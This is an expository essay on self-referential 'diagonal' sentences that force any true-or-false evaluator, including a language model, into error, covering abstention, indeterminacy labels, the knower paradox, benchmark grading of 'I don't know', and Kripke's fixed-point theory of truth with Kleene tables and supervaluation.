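# Abstention, indeterminate answers and self-referential errors in model truth judgements

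## What is a question that a model cannot answer correctly?

A truth judgement is a model's classification of a sentence as true or false. Most wrong judgements come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, which a better model would avoid. But a sentence can also be about the model's judgement of that same sentence, and it can be worded so that either judgement is wrong. The idea comes from the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Scholars often credit the paradox to Eubulides the Megarian, of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). The idea took its modern mathematical form in the logic of the 1930s.

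The obvious remedy is to allow the model a third response. It could abstain, by staying silent or saying "I don't know", which makes no claim about the sentence and so cannot be false. Or it could give an indeterminacy verdict, claiming that the sentence is neither true nor false, and this claim can be false like any other. What either response achieves depends on what goes wrong when a model has only two answers.

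Let M be a program that accepts any sentence as input and must, after finitely many steps, print "true" or "false". It always gives the same answer to the same sentence. M may be a lookup table, a theorem prover or a language model; the argument uses nothing about how it works. Now give M the following sentence, D:

D: M does not answer "true" to this sentence.

M can print only "true" or "false", and D states that M does not answer "true". If M prints "true", then D is false and the answer is wrong. If M prints "false", then M has not answered "true", so D is true and the answer is again wrong.

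D is a diagonal sentence for M, which means that its truth value depends on M's answer to it and always makes that answer wrong. The argument guarantees an error but not its direction, since a program that always prints "true" calls its diagonal sentence true when it is false, and one that always prints "false" makes the opposite error. Other programs can still classify D correctly. A second program, N, can run M and, if M prints "false", answer that D is true, although N has a diagonal sentence of its own. Self-reference alone does not force an error, because M would be correct whichever answer it gave to the sentence "M answers 'true' to this sentence".

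### Self-reference without the word "this"

Banning the phrase "this sentence" would not solve the problem, because a sentence can refer to itself without it. The philosopher W. V. Quine's version of the liar, which Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses as a standard example, takes the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and appends it to its own quotation. The result is a complete sentence that refers to itself. Replacing "yields falsehood" with "yields a sentence to which M does not answer 'true'" produces D in the same way.

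Programs can do the equivalent. Stephen Kleene stated and proved the recursion theorem in a short note in 1938 (Moschovakis, 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*). Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, puts it informally as saying that a program can have access to its own code. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states that for any program A that takes a pair of inputs, there is a program R that, on any input w, behaves as A does on the pair consisting of R's own text and w.

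The proof is a construction. Write a program F that takes the text of any program P and prints the text of a new program with two steps:

1. Run P on P's own text, and call the output r.
2. Run A on the pair (r, w).

Now we run F on its own text and call the program it prints R. In its first step, R also runs F on F's text, so the output r is R's own text. The second step then applies A to R's text and w, as required. R computes the copy of its text in the first step rather than starting with one.

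This theorem lets us construct a program R that makes M give a wrong answer about an ordinary statement of what a program does. R computes its own text, forms the sentence "R accepts the empty input" with that text written out in full, and runs M on the sentence. If M prints "true", R rejects, and if M prints "false", R accepts, so M's judgement about R is wrong. R has to contain a working copy of M, which for a large neural network means all of its weights. Fenner uses the same construction to show that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program accepts the input, a problem closely related to the halting problem.

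Formal logic has a counterpart to the recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma. Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that arithmetic can describe formulas by way of their codes. Write ⟨ψ⟩ for the code of ψ. The lemma states that for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ for which the theory proves

ψ ↔ φ⟨ψ⟩.

Informally, for any property of sentences that the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. Halbach (2025), in *Diagonalization and the Paradoxes*, builds such a sentence, ψ, from two operations, quotation and substitution. The diagonalisation of a formula is the result of replacing its variable with the formula's own quotation. Diagonalising the formula "the diagonalisation of v has property φ" gives a sentence which states that the diagonalisation of that formula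 has φ, and that diagonalisation is the sentence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ψ is not strictly self-referential, because the lemma supplies only an equivalence, but an equivalence is enough for the argument about M. If φ(x) is "M does not answer 'true' to the sentence with code x", the lemma gives D as a sentence of arithmetic.

### Liar sentences and diagonal sentences

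People often treat D and the liar as one problem because they are so similar, but a liar sentence doesn't mention a model. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives a contradiction from L using two rules about truth. "Capture" lets us infer from a sentence that it is true, and "release" lets us infer a sentence from its truth. Either L is true or it is not. If L is true, release gives L, so L is not true. If L is not true, then L holds by definition, so by capture L is true. Either way, L is both true and not true.

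Both cases of the argument about M end with M making a mistake, which is possible, but the liar argument ends in a contradiction, so we have to give up one of its assumptions. A natural candidate is the assumption that L is either true or false. If L is neither, it falls into a truth-value gap, which is the idea behind Saul Kripke's theory of truth.

Even if L is neither true nor false, it would be a factual error to say the same of D. D is about whether M prints "true" when it receives D, and M always halts, so anyone can find out by running M. Once M has printed "false", D is true, and this can be proved in arithmetic by following M's computation step by step.

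*The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (Rosko, 2025) gives an example in which truth is clearly defined. SAT is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Rosko works in a small language of Boolean expressions that can be applied to their own codes, and shows, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Rocq, that every solver written in the language misclassifies an instance built from that solver. The same holds for verifiers, which accept a claim when some piece of evidence passes their test. The diagonal claim for a verifier v is that v accepts no evidence for that same claim. If v is a plain circuit, this amounts to the claim that a certain formula, no larger than v, is unsatisfiable. A truth table with at most 2^|v| rows settles this, where |v| is the number of nodes in v. In one worked example, a verifier of 20 nodes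 accepts its own diagonal claim, and the table shows that the claim is false. But if one writes the truth-table method as an expression in the language, it gets its own diagonal instance wrong. The method is the same in both cases, and the table avoids this error only because it is outside the language.

### The truth schema and Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski turned the liar into a theorem. He required any adequate account of truth to yield, for every sentence φ, the equivalence

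φ ↔ T⟨φ⟩,

where T⟨φ⟩ means "φ is true". This is the truth schema, or schema T. One instance is that snow is white if and only if "snow is white" is true. Tarski's theorem is that any theory which extends first-order arithmetic and contains every instance of the schema is inconsistent. The proof takes two steps. The diagonal lemma, applied to "is not true", gives a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩. The schema gives λ ↔ T⟨λ⟩. Together they yield T⟨λ⟩ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩. Halbach states the consequence as the undefinability of truth: in a consistent theory of this kind, no formula τ(x) exists for which the theory proves all the equivalences between ψ and τ⟨ψ⟩.

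The same argument works with "M answers 'true' to" in place of T. The lemma gives a sentence D that holds if and only if M does not answer "true" to it. If M were right about every sentence, D would also hold if and only if M did answer "true" to it, which is the same contradiction as before. M exists and arithmetic can describe its computation, so the false assumption here is that M is right about every sentence. In Tarski's case, the predicate is right about every sentence by definition, so the false assumption is that arithmetic can express it.

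### The common pattern

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere showed that Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox, Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem all follow one scheme. Yanofsky restates it with nothing more than sets and functions. Let Y be a set of values and α a function from Y to Y without a fixed point, that is, with no value y for which α(y) = y. Let f be any function that assigns a value in Y to each pair of elements of a set T. Define

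g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

Then no element t₀ represents g, in the sense that g(t) = f(t, t₀) for all t. If one did, setting t = t₀ would give f(t₀, t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)), so f(t₀, t₀) would be a fixed point of α. The argument is called diagonal because g changes every entry f(t, t) on the diagonal of a square table of the values of f.

To apply this to M, let Y be {true, false} and let α be negation, which swaps the two values and so has no fixed point. Let T be the set of phrases with one blank, and let f(s, t) be M's answer to the sentence formed by filling the blank in t with the quotation of s. If the language can describe M's answers, it contains a phrase t₀ that means "M does not answer 'true' when the blank in ___ is filled with that phrase's own quotation". When the blank in t₀ is filled with the quotation of s, the correct answer is the opposite of f(s, s), which is g(s). If M were right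 about all such sentences, t₀ would represent g, and negation would have a fixed point. So no evaluator that always answers "true" or "false" can be right about everything the language can express about it. Yanofsky prefers to call such results "limitations" and to reserve "paradox" for what follows from ignoring them.

The qualification "about it" matters because some languages do allow a perfect judge. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, is decidable, meaning that a program can classify all its sentences correctly. Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, considers adding one symbol to such a language, ASK, whose value is the judge's verdict on the expression in which it occurs. One expression then succeeds exactly when the judge rules that it fails. The judge must either reject it when it succeeds, accept it when it fails,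 or give no verdict. The same expression causes this problem for every judge, whereas D names M and causes it only for M. The English word "you" works similarly, since "you will not answer 'true' to this sentence" is a diagonal sentence for whichever model receives it.

The limitation also does not seem to depend on M being a digital computer. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved impossibility results for physical devices that observe, predict or remember. These results hold regardless of the precise laws of physics, and Wolpert likened them to the halting theorem.

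### Soundness, coverage and abstention

Sifnaios's silent judge has given no verdict, and therefore no wrong one. Describing such cases requires two measures, soundness and coverage. Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, define a partial evaluator as one that may accept a statement, reject it or leave it undecided, and count it as sound if everything it accepts is true and everything it rejects is false. Soundness therefore means never giving a wrong definite answer, and an abstention cannot violate it. Coverage is the set of questions that receive a definite answer, or their share of the total. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), which studies systems that answer Yes, No or Abstain, also states soundness and coverage as separate conditions.

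Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 99 are ordinary and one is the sentence "the model under test does not answer 'true' to this sentence". Five models that make no mistakes on the ordinary questions they answer might score as follows.

| Model's policy | Definite answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" or "false" | 100 | 1 | 100% | No |
| Abstains on the diagonal sentence only | 99 | 0 | 99% | Yes |
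| Abstains on one ordinary question only | 99 | 1 | 99% | No |
| Abstains on the diagonal sentence and 39 others | 60 | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | Yes |

The model in the first row cannot decline a question, so it has full coverage, but its answer to the diagonal sentence makes it unsound. The model in the last row shows that soundness is easy to achieve when coverage does not matter. The second and third models have the same percentage coverage and differ only in which question they declined. Being able to abstain did not help the third model, because it declined the wrong question.

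## Does a third answer remove the error?

Suppose M gains a third output, U, alongside T for "true" and F for "false". For now, U is only a symbol. M still prints exactly one output for every sentence, and always the same one for the same sentence. For any set S of outputs, we can write a sentence about M's own answer:

M's answer to this sentence is in S.

There are eight such sentences, one for each subset S of the three outputs, so they can all be checked by hand. T is a right answer exactly when S contains T, because printing T then makes the sentence true. F is a right answer exactly when S does not contain F, because printing F then makes the sentence false.

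| S | What the sentence states | Is T right? | Is F right? | If M prints U, the sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | M gives none of the three answers | No | Yes | False |
| {T} | M answers T | Yes | Yes | False |
| {F} | M answers F | No | No | False |
| {U} | M answers U | No | Yes | True |
| {T, F} | M answers T or F | Yes | No | False |
| {T, U} | M does not answer F | Yes | Yes | True |
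| {F, U} | M does not answer T | No | No | True |
| {T, F, U} | M gives one of the three answers | Yes | No | True |

Six of the sentences have at least one correct definite answer. Even "M answers U to this sentence" is harmless, since M can print F and be right. Only {F} and {F, U} leave M without a correct definite answer. The sentence for {F, U} is D from the previous section, "M does not answer 'true' to this sentence". The sentence for {F} is

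E: M answers "false" to this sentence.

When M had only two outputs, D and E were equivalent, because M had to answer "false" if it did not answer "true". If M can also print U, they differ, because printing U makes D true and E false. Both sentences therefore have a truth value whatever M prints, and whether U is a mistake depends on what U means.

### What the third answer claims

If answering U makes no claim, like leaving an exam question blank, it cannot be wrong. M then fails to classify D as true and E as false, though anyone who sees its output can do both. A sound model cannot avoid these omissions, because answering T or F would be wrong for either sentence.

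If U means "this sentence is neither true nor false", it is a third wrong answer to D and E for every model. When M prints U in response to E, it has not answered "false", so E is false and therefore has a truth value. When M prints U in response to D, D is true, so it has a truth value too. U is a more plausible answer to the liar sentence, whose status does not depend on what M prints, although revenge paradoxes arise for theories that put the liar in a truth-value gap.

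"I don't know" is harder to classify. It usually counts as abstention because it makes no claim about the sentence, but it does make a claim about M. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a degenerate model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids errors, "assuming IDK is not an error". That assumption is safe for a question about a stranger's birthday, but it can fail for D. Suppose M follows the rule "print U whenever T and F would both be wrong", and knows that it follows this rule. Before printing anything, M can work out that it will print U in response to D, and therefore that D is true. If U means "I don't know whether D is true", its answer is then a false claim about M. A blank or "I cannot answer this correctly" would have been a better response.

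Tests of language models often merge these readings. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, uses a grading rule that searches the first sentence of a reply for certain phrases. The rule counts "I don't know", "cannot answer", "no answer" and "unknown" as abstentions, along with any reply that reaches the length limit before the model has finished reasoning. But an unfinished reply makes no claim, "I don't know" describes the model, and "unknown" could mean that nobody knows. Merging them matters little for the short factual questions the rule is designed for. On a true-or-false question, though, the rule could misgrade "neither true nor false", which is not on its list of phrases. It marks a reply that isn't an abstention as correct if the reply contains the correct answer as a whole phrase, so it would accept "neither true nor false" when the correct answer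 is "true".

### "I don't know" and the knower paradox

D is about what M prints, so M can know that D is true and keep quiet about it. This is no longer possible when the sentence is about M's knowledge:

K: M does not know that this sentence is true.

If M replies "I don't know whether K is true", it implies that it does not know K to be true. This is exactly what K states, so the reply commits M to K. Whether M is entitled to K is the subject of the knower paradox, which the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960.

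1. Suppose that M knows K.
2. Whatever anyone knows is true, so K is true.
3. K states that M does not know it, so M does not know K. This contradicts the supposition.
4. Therefore M does not know K.
5. That is what K states, so we have proved K.
6. M can follow this proof too, so M knows K. This contradicts step 4.

Kaplan and Montague came to the paradox from the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test next week on a day that the students cannot know in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, they read the announcement as including the words "or this announcement is known to be false", then reduced the number of possible test days to zero, which left "This sentence is known to be false". Commentators later moved the negation by mistake, producing the cleaner "not known" version. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience,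 and the Knower*, uses the paradox to argue against the idea of omniscience.

*Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak, 2017) sets out the three principles behind the contradiction: knowledge implies truth, an agent can know this, and an agent that knows one thing can come to know what follows from it by elementary reasoning. Step 2 uses the first principle, and step 6 uses the other two. Hardly anyone is willing to give up the first, so most of the debate has been about which of the others to reject. Jerzak keeps all three and blocks step 4 by weakening the logic, so that deriving a contradiction from a supposition no longer proves the supposition false.

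Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, considers an idealised machine whose knowledge is the set of sentences that some program lists, all of them true. Such a machine can know which program it is or that everything it knows is true, but not both. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) states the same limit and constructs a machine that does know its own code number. The limit comes from the knower argument. A machine that knows its program's code number, e, can use the diagonal lemma to build a sentence equivalent to "program e does not list this sentence", which is K for that machine. If it also knew that program e lists only truths, it could carry out all six steps of the argument.

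Suppose M is a machine of this kind and knows its code. Program e cannot list K, because it lists only truths and listing K would make K false. So K is true and M does not know it, which makes "I don't know" a true reply. But M does not know that this reply is true, because knowing that program e does not list K would amount to knowing K. A machine that says only what it knows therefore has to stay silent in response to K, since it cannot even say "I don't know".

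Belief leads to a similar problem, although a belief need not be true. The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave the example "You do not believe this sentence". *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) considers an agent that always knows whether it believes such a sentence. If the agent does not believe the sentence, it knows this, so it is certain that the sentence is true and ought to believe it. But if it does believe the sentence, it knows that too, so it is certain that the sentence is false. One reply is that evidence does not support a belief if holding that belief would destroy the evidence. An agent would then have to ask what its evidence would support if it already held the belief. Caie finds this reply elegant but insufficient, because a version of the paradox that treats beliefs as attitudes to propositions uses no principle about evidence.

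### Asking the model again

Suppose that M prints U in response to D on Monday. On Tuesday we show M the record of Monday's answers and give it a new sentence:

D₂: On Monday, M did not answer "true" to D.

M detects that it printed U for D, and correctly prints T for D₂. Because M always gives the same answer to D, the truth of D₂ implies that D is also true, so M's answer to D₂ in effect affirms D. D remains true because it is about M's answer to D, and D₂ is a different input. If we gave M D again, it would still have to print U.

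Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, examines a case in which someone writes "The sentence on line 1 is not true" on line 1 of a page. If the sentence were true, it would not be true, so we conclude that it is not true. We can write this conclusion on line 2 in exactly the same words, yet line 2 seems correct and line 1 defective. In a version about knowledge, line 1 reads "What is written on line 1 is not known by Jill to be true". Jill works out that she does not know it, writes the same words on line 2, and knows that line 2 is true.

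Gaifman's solution gives truth values to particular occurrences of a sentence, called tokens, so two tokens with identical words can have different values. An algorithm assigns the values by following references. Evaluating line 1 requires its own value. This forms a closed loop, so the algorithm assigns line 1 the value GAP. Line 2 refers to the loop but is not part of it. Once line 1 has the value GAP, the claim that line 1 is true counts as false, so line 2, which denies that claim, counts as true. Gaifman describes GAP as "recognized failure", meaning that it is more than a missing value because it records a conclusion that later evaluations can use.

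M's U on Monday plays the same part, since Tuesday's answer relies on it. Unlike line 2, which states that line 1 is not true, M's second answer shows that D, the sentence M declined, is true. D is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "blindspot", a consistent proposition that is out of reach for a particular person, method or time. M cannot state that D is true in its answer to D, but it can do so in a later answer, and so can an outsider.

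Asking again works only because D mentions a single answer. It fails for the sentence "M never answers 'true' to this sentence or to any later question about whether it is true". If M abstains every time, the sentence is true, but M can never answer "true" without making it false.

### More labels

Adding more labels for "neither" does not reduce the share of these sentences that M gets wrong whatever it outputs. Suppose M's designers add a label U₂, meaning "indeterminate in some deeper way", for the cases in which U fails. M now has four outputs, which form 16 sets. T and F both fail exactly when the set contains F but not T, and four of the 16 sets do. With n labels in addition to T and F, there are 2^(n+2) sets, and 2^n of them contain F but not T, so the share is always a quarter. Every label that means some kind of "neither" is wrong about all of these sentences, because M's output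 always settles whether each one is true or false.

The argument extends to labels with other meanings. Any answer either rules out that the sentence is true or leaves that possibility open, and the same goes for its being false. T rules out falsity, F rules out truth, and the "neither" labels rule out both. Now give M this sentence:

M's answer to this sentence rules out that the sentence is true.

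If M's answer rules out that the sentence is true, the sentence is true and the answer is wrong. If the answer leaves truth open, the sentence is false, so the answer is wrong unless it leaves falsity open too. So only an answer compatible with both truth values can avoid being wrong. When M's labels are T, F and "neither", the sentence is another way of stating D.

The answer "true or false" is always correct for a sentence that describes M's output, because every such sentence has one of these two values. But because it is correct for all of them, it gives no information about which value any of them has. "I cannot answer this correctly" is also correct for D and E. It gives information about M's position but leaves open whether the sentence is true. If we add a label that makes a more specific claim about the truth value, some sentence can make that label wrong too.

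### When abstention has consequences

A blank answer is never false, but a grader can still count it as a failure, and a system built around the model can turn it into a definite answer.

If a grader penalises abstention on every sentence that has a truth value, M fails on both D and E with any of its three outputs, because both sentences have truth values whatever M prints. Passing these test items is then impossible in the same way that answering correctly was impossible with two outputs.

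Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". They conclude that a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise similar model that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, because a guess is sometimes right. On D, however, no guess can be right, so all three outputs score zero and the two models tie. A scoring rule that deducted points for wrong answers would favour the blank.

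Giving credit for abstention creates a different problem, because the grader must decide which questions a model should decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as accurate and abstention on an answerable item as over-cautious. When instructed to abstain where appropriate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered an item they should have declined, but they abstained on 10% of answerable items. It is unclear how such a test should classify D. If "answerable" means having a truth value, D is answerable, and M loses credit for the only response that is not wrong. If it means that the model under test could answer correctly, M should decline D, but N, the second program from the previous section, should answer it because it runs M first, so no single answer key works for every model.

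How answers are graded also affects what an impossibility result means. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the prompt "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating". Any sentence the model generates fails to meet the request, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is fair if the aim is to measure task completion, but a model that refuses has not necessarily hallucinated, because a refusal need not contain a false statement.

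A default action can cause an actual error. George Boolos's logic puzzle has three gods: one always tells the truth, one always lies and one answers at random. In *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, Rabern and Rabern (2008) imagine asking a god whether he will answer that same question with his language's word for "no". The truthful god cannot answer "yes" or "no" without saying something false, so in their scenario his head explodes. The gods can stand in six possible orders, and two questions with two outcomes each can distinguish only four. Rabern and Rabern show that two questions are enough to identify the gods if an explosion can serve as a third outcome.

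Novozhilov (2012), in *The hardest logic puzzle ever becomes even tougher*, considers adding the rule that a god who cannot answer will say "no". The truthful god would then answer "no" to the question above, falsely denying that he is going to say "no". The rule also removes the third outcome, so the questioner can no longer distinguish a forced "no" from a sincere one.

The same thing happens if an automated system uses M to check statements and treats U as "no". Suppose M prints U in response to both D and E. The system is then right about E, which is false, and wrong about D, which is true. If it treated U as "yes" instead, it would be right about D and wrong about E. Its designers could try to choose a default for each sentence separately, but the system would still have only two verdicts, and so it has a diagonal sentence of its own:

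The system does not give the verdict "yes" to this sentence.

M can print U without making a false claim, but the system then converts U into one of two verdicts, and either one is wrong, as with D when M had only two outputs. To avoid the error, the system has to pass U on as a separate outcome, and whoever acts on its verdicts has to decide what to do when it returns U instead.

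## How do truth-value gaps stop the liar paradox?

Deriving a contradiction from the liar sentence L, "L is not true", requires the premise that L is either true or not true. Putting L in a truth-value gap removes that premise, but we then need to know the status of longer sentences that contain L, and which other sentences belong in the gap. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, complained that earlier writers on gaps had mostly made suggestions and had rarely given a precise account of a language that could describe its own sentences and contained its own truth predicate. He used Stephen Kleene's rules for compound sentences and showed how to find the true and false sentences in stages.

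### Kleene's tables

In strong Kleene logic, a sentence can be true, false or neither (a truth-value gap), and the status of a compound sentence depends only on the statuses of its parts.

| P | not P |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| gap | gap |
| false | true |

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | gap | gap | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| gap | gap | gap | gap |
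| gap | false | false | gap |
| false | false | false | false |

The order of P and Q makes no difference. "Every" works like a long "and", and "some" like a long "or". If one part has a gap, the whole sentence still has a truth value when the other part is enough to determine it, so "snow is white or L" is true, and "snow is black and L" is false.

Hazen and Pelletier (2017), in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M*, suggest reading a gap as "true or false, but I don't know which". This explains every entry in the tables, but it is misleading for "P or not P", which would be true on that reading whatever P turned out to be. In the tables, "P or not P" is a gap whenever P is, because "not P" is then also a gap and "or" between any two gaps gives a gap, even when one is the negation of the other.

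A sentence whose simplest parts are all gaps is itself a gap, so every logical law fails. The law of excluded middle, that every sentence of the form "P or not P" is true, fails even though none of its instances is false. Even "if P then P" fails, since it means "not P or P". Some rules of inference still hold, including the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". If P is true, "not P" is false, so "not P or Q" can be true only if Q is true.

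The first step of the liar argument, "L is true or L is not true", now has no truth value. Another version skips this step. It supposes that L is true, derives a contradiction, and concludes that L is not true, which is L itself. Strong Kleene logic blocks this conclusion because a supposition that leads to a contradiction may have no truth value, and then its negation has none either. Jerzak's reply to the knower paradox uses the same kind of restriction.

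Gaps also keep the common pattern behind the paradoxes from producing a contradiction. That pattern requires a function without a fixed point, such as negation on the two values true and false. Once there are gaps, negation has a fixed point, because the negation of a gap is a gap.

### Building up "true" in stages

Kripke starts with a language that has no word for truth and in which every sentence is true or false. He adds the predicate "true" and interprets it using two lists that never overlap, the extension and the antiextension. The sentence "X is true" is true if X is in the extension, false if X is in the antiextension, and has no truth value (a gap) if X is in neither.

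Both lists are empty at stage 0. We evaluate every sentence using these lists and Kleene's tables. For stage 1, we put all the sentences that came out true in the extension and all those that came out false in the antiextension, along with everything that is not a sentence, such as snow. Then we evaluate every sentence again, and so on. Take these six sentences:

- A: Snow is white.
- B: A is true.
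- C: B is true.
- G: A is not true.
- L: L is not true.
- H: H is true.

L is the liar and H is called the truth-teller. The stages go as follows, leaving out all other sentences.

| Stage | Extension at the start | Antiextension at the start | Come out true | Come out false | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | A | none | B, C, G, L, H |
| 1 | A | none | A, B | G | C, L, H |
| 2 | A, B | G | A, B, C | G | L, H |
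| 3 | A, B, C | G | A, B, C | G | L, H |

At stage 0, only A has a truth value, because it is the only one of the six sentences that does not use the word "true". A's value determines the truth values of B and G at stage 1, and B's value determines C's at stage 2. Stage 3 returns the same two lists it started with, so another round would change nothing.

L never gets a truth value. It could come out true only if it were already in the antiextension, having come out false at an earlier stage. It could come out false only if it had already come out true, so neither can happen first. H also stays in the gap, because it could come out true only if it were already true, and false only if it were already false.

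Kripke compares the stages to someone learning the word "true". The learner knows that snow is white, and we explain that one may call a sentence true exactly when one may assert it. At first this doesn't help with sentences that contain "true". But the learner can now assert B, then C, and eventually general claims such as "some sentence printed in the New York Daily News on October 7, 1971 is true", if the newspaper printed a suitable sentence.

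A gap in this process is closer to abstaining than to judging a sentence indeterminate. B has no truth value at stage 0 only because the evaluation has not yet reached it, and nobody has claimed that it is neither true nor false. Kripke insisted that "undefined" is not an extra truth value. The claim that L will never receive a value is made from outside the process, by someone who has studied all of it.

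### Why the process must stop

The full language has infinitely many sentences, and some of them take longer to settle. After C comes "C is true", then "'C is true' is true", and so on, with one more settled at each stage. The construction therefore needs a further stage, ω, after all the finite ones. The extension at ω contains every sentence that was in the extension at some finite stage, and the antiextension is formed in the same way. The sentence "every sentence in the series A, B, C, … is true" is true for the first time at stage ω. The process then continues to stage ω + 1 and beyond.

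The process has to stop eventually because it is monotonic. If we add sentences to the two lists without removing any, every true sentence stays true and every false sentence stays false, though some gaps may become true or false. This follows from Kleene's tables. If a sentence has a definite truth value despite a gap in one part, replacing the gap with either truth value would give the same result. For instance, "true or gap" is true, and so are "true or true" and "true or false".

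The lists for stage 0 are empty, so the lists for stage 1 contain them. By monotonicity, whatever stage 0 settled stays settled at stage 1, so the lists for stage 2 contain those for stage 1, and the same reasoning applies to every later stage. Each stage therefore either adds at least one sentence or leaves the lists unchanged. Because the language has only a given set of sentences to add, the additions must run out. The result is a fixed point, a pair of lists that evaluation returns unchanged. For arithmetic, reaching it takes more stages than any program could arrange in order.

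The argument would fail if "not" turned a gap into a truth. L would then be true at stage 0, because "L is true" would be a gap. At stage 1, L would be in the extension and therefore false. At stage 2 it would be true again, and the lists would never stop changing.

Restricting which sentences can count as true also secures monotonicity. In *Minimising disquotational truth*, Brocci and Leigh (2026) study a theory that keeps classical logic but applies Tarski's truth schema only to sentences in which every "true" lies within an even number of negations. The schema therefore applies to H, which has no negation, but not to L, which has one. Adding sentences to the extension of "true" can never make a sentence that meets this condition stop being true, so the same argument gives a fixed point.

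### Grounded sentences and truth-tellers

The fixed point we reach from empty lists is the least one, which means that every other fixed point agrees with it on all the sentences it settles. The lists of any fixed point contain the empty lists we start from. Evaluation leaves that fixed point unchanged, so by monotonicity its lists also contain the lists we reach at every later stage.

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and defines its level as the first stage at which it has one. A has level 0, B and G have level 1, and C has level 2. L and H are ungrounded. The diagonal sentence D is grounded and has level 0, because it is about what M prints and does not use the truth predicate.

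Sentences can refer to each other in a circle and still be grounded. In one of Kripke's examples, John Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about everything Dean says. Suppose Dean has also made one plain, true statement about Watergate, and everything else Nixon has said about it is plainly false. Dean's plain statement is true at stage 0, which makes Nixon's general claim false at stage 1. All of Nixon's statements are then in the antiextension, so Dean's general claim is true at stage 2.

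Tarski's response to the liar handles this case less easily. He used a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate that applies only to sentences of the language below it. If Dean's claim and Nixon's each had a fixed place in the hierarchy, at most one of them could cover the other.

The truth-teller shows that there are other fixed points. If we start with H in the extension instead of with empty lists, H is true at stage 0 and stays true. If we start with H in the antiextension, it stays false. Both processes are monotone and end in a fixed point.

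| Sentence | Least fixed point | Fixed point reached with H true | Fixed point reached with H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | true | true | true |
| G | false | false | false |
| H | gap | true | false |
| H or not H | gap | true | true |
| L | gap | gap | gap |

Either value for H is consistent with everything we told the learner about "true", and nothing favours one over the other. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a course handout, shows how to construct infinitely many truth-tellers and make any of them true, any others false and the rest gaps. No fixed point gives L a value, because L would come out false if it were in the extension and true if it were in the antiextension. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no truth value in any fixed point, so L is paradoxical and H is only ungrounded.

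*Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) calls an ungrounded sentence inevitable if it can take only one of the two truth values. "H or not H" is inevitably true, but making it true in strong Kleene logic requires an arbitrary choice of value for H. The sentence "either this sentence or its negation is true" needs no such choice. It can be true, because its first half is then true. It cannot be false, because its negation would then be true, which would make its second half, and so the whole sentence, true. A reader who wants to settle as many sentences as possible without arbitrary choices can go beyond the least fixed point and count this sentence as true. Kripke notes that there is a largest fixed point that avoids arbitrary choices, though he thinks the least fixed point is probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth.

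### Supervaluation

Strong Kleene logic leaves many harmless sentences without a truth value. "Every true sentence is true" is one, because its instance "if L is true, then L is true" has no truth value. To make such sentences true, Kripke suggested replacing Kleene's tables with a method from van Fraassen's *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (1966).

Van Fraassen was interested in names that refer to nothing. If Pegasus does not exist, there is no good reason to call "Pegasus has a white hind leg" true or false. He considered every way of assigning this sentence a truth value while following the ordinary two-valued rules for compound sentences. A sentence counts as true if it is true under all the assignments, false if it is false under all of them, and a gap otherwise. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is a gap, but "Pegasus has a white hind leg or Pegasus does not have a white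 hind leg" is true, because each assignment makes one half or the other true. This method, called supervaluation, allows gaps and keeps every logical truth of classical logic.

For the predicate "true", the assignments are all the ways of completing the two lists so that everything is in one or the other. At stage 0 the lists are empty, so every completion is allowed. Completions that put L in the extension make L false, and those that put it in the antiextension make it true, so L is a gap. But "L is true or L is not true" is true in every completion. Monotonicity holds because longer lists leave fewer completions, and a sentence that was true in all the completions is still true in those that remain. The process therefore stops at a least fixed point, as before. The two schemes compare as follows at their least fixed points.

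| Sentence | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow is white or L | true | true |
| L is true or L is not true | gap | true |
| If L, then L | gap | true |
| Every true sentence is true | gap | true |
| L | gap | gap |
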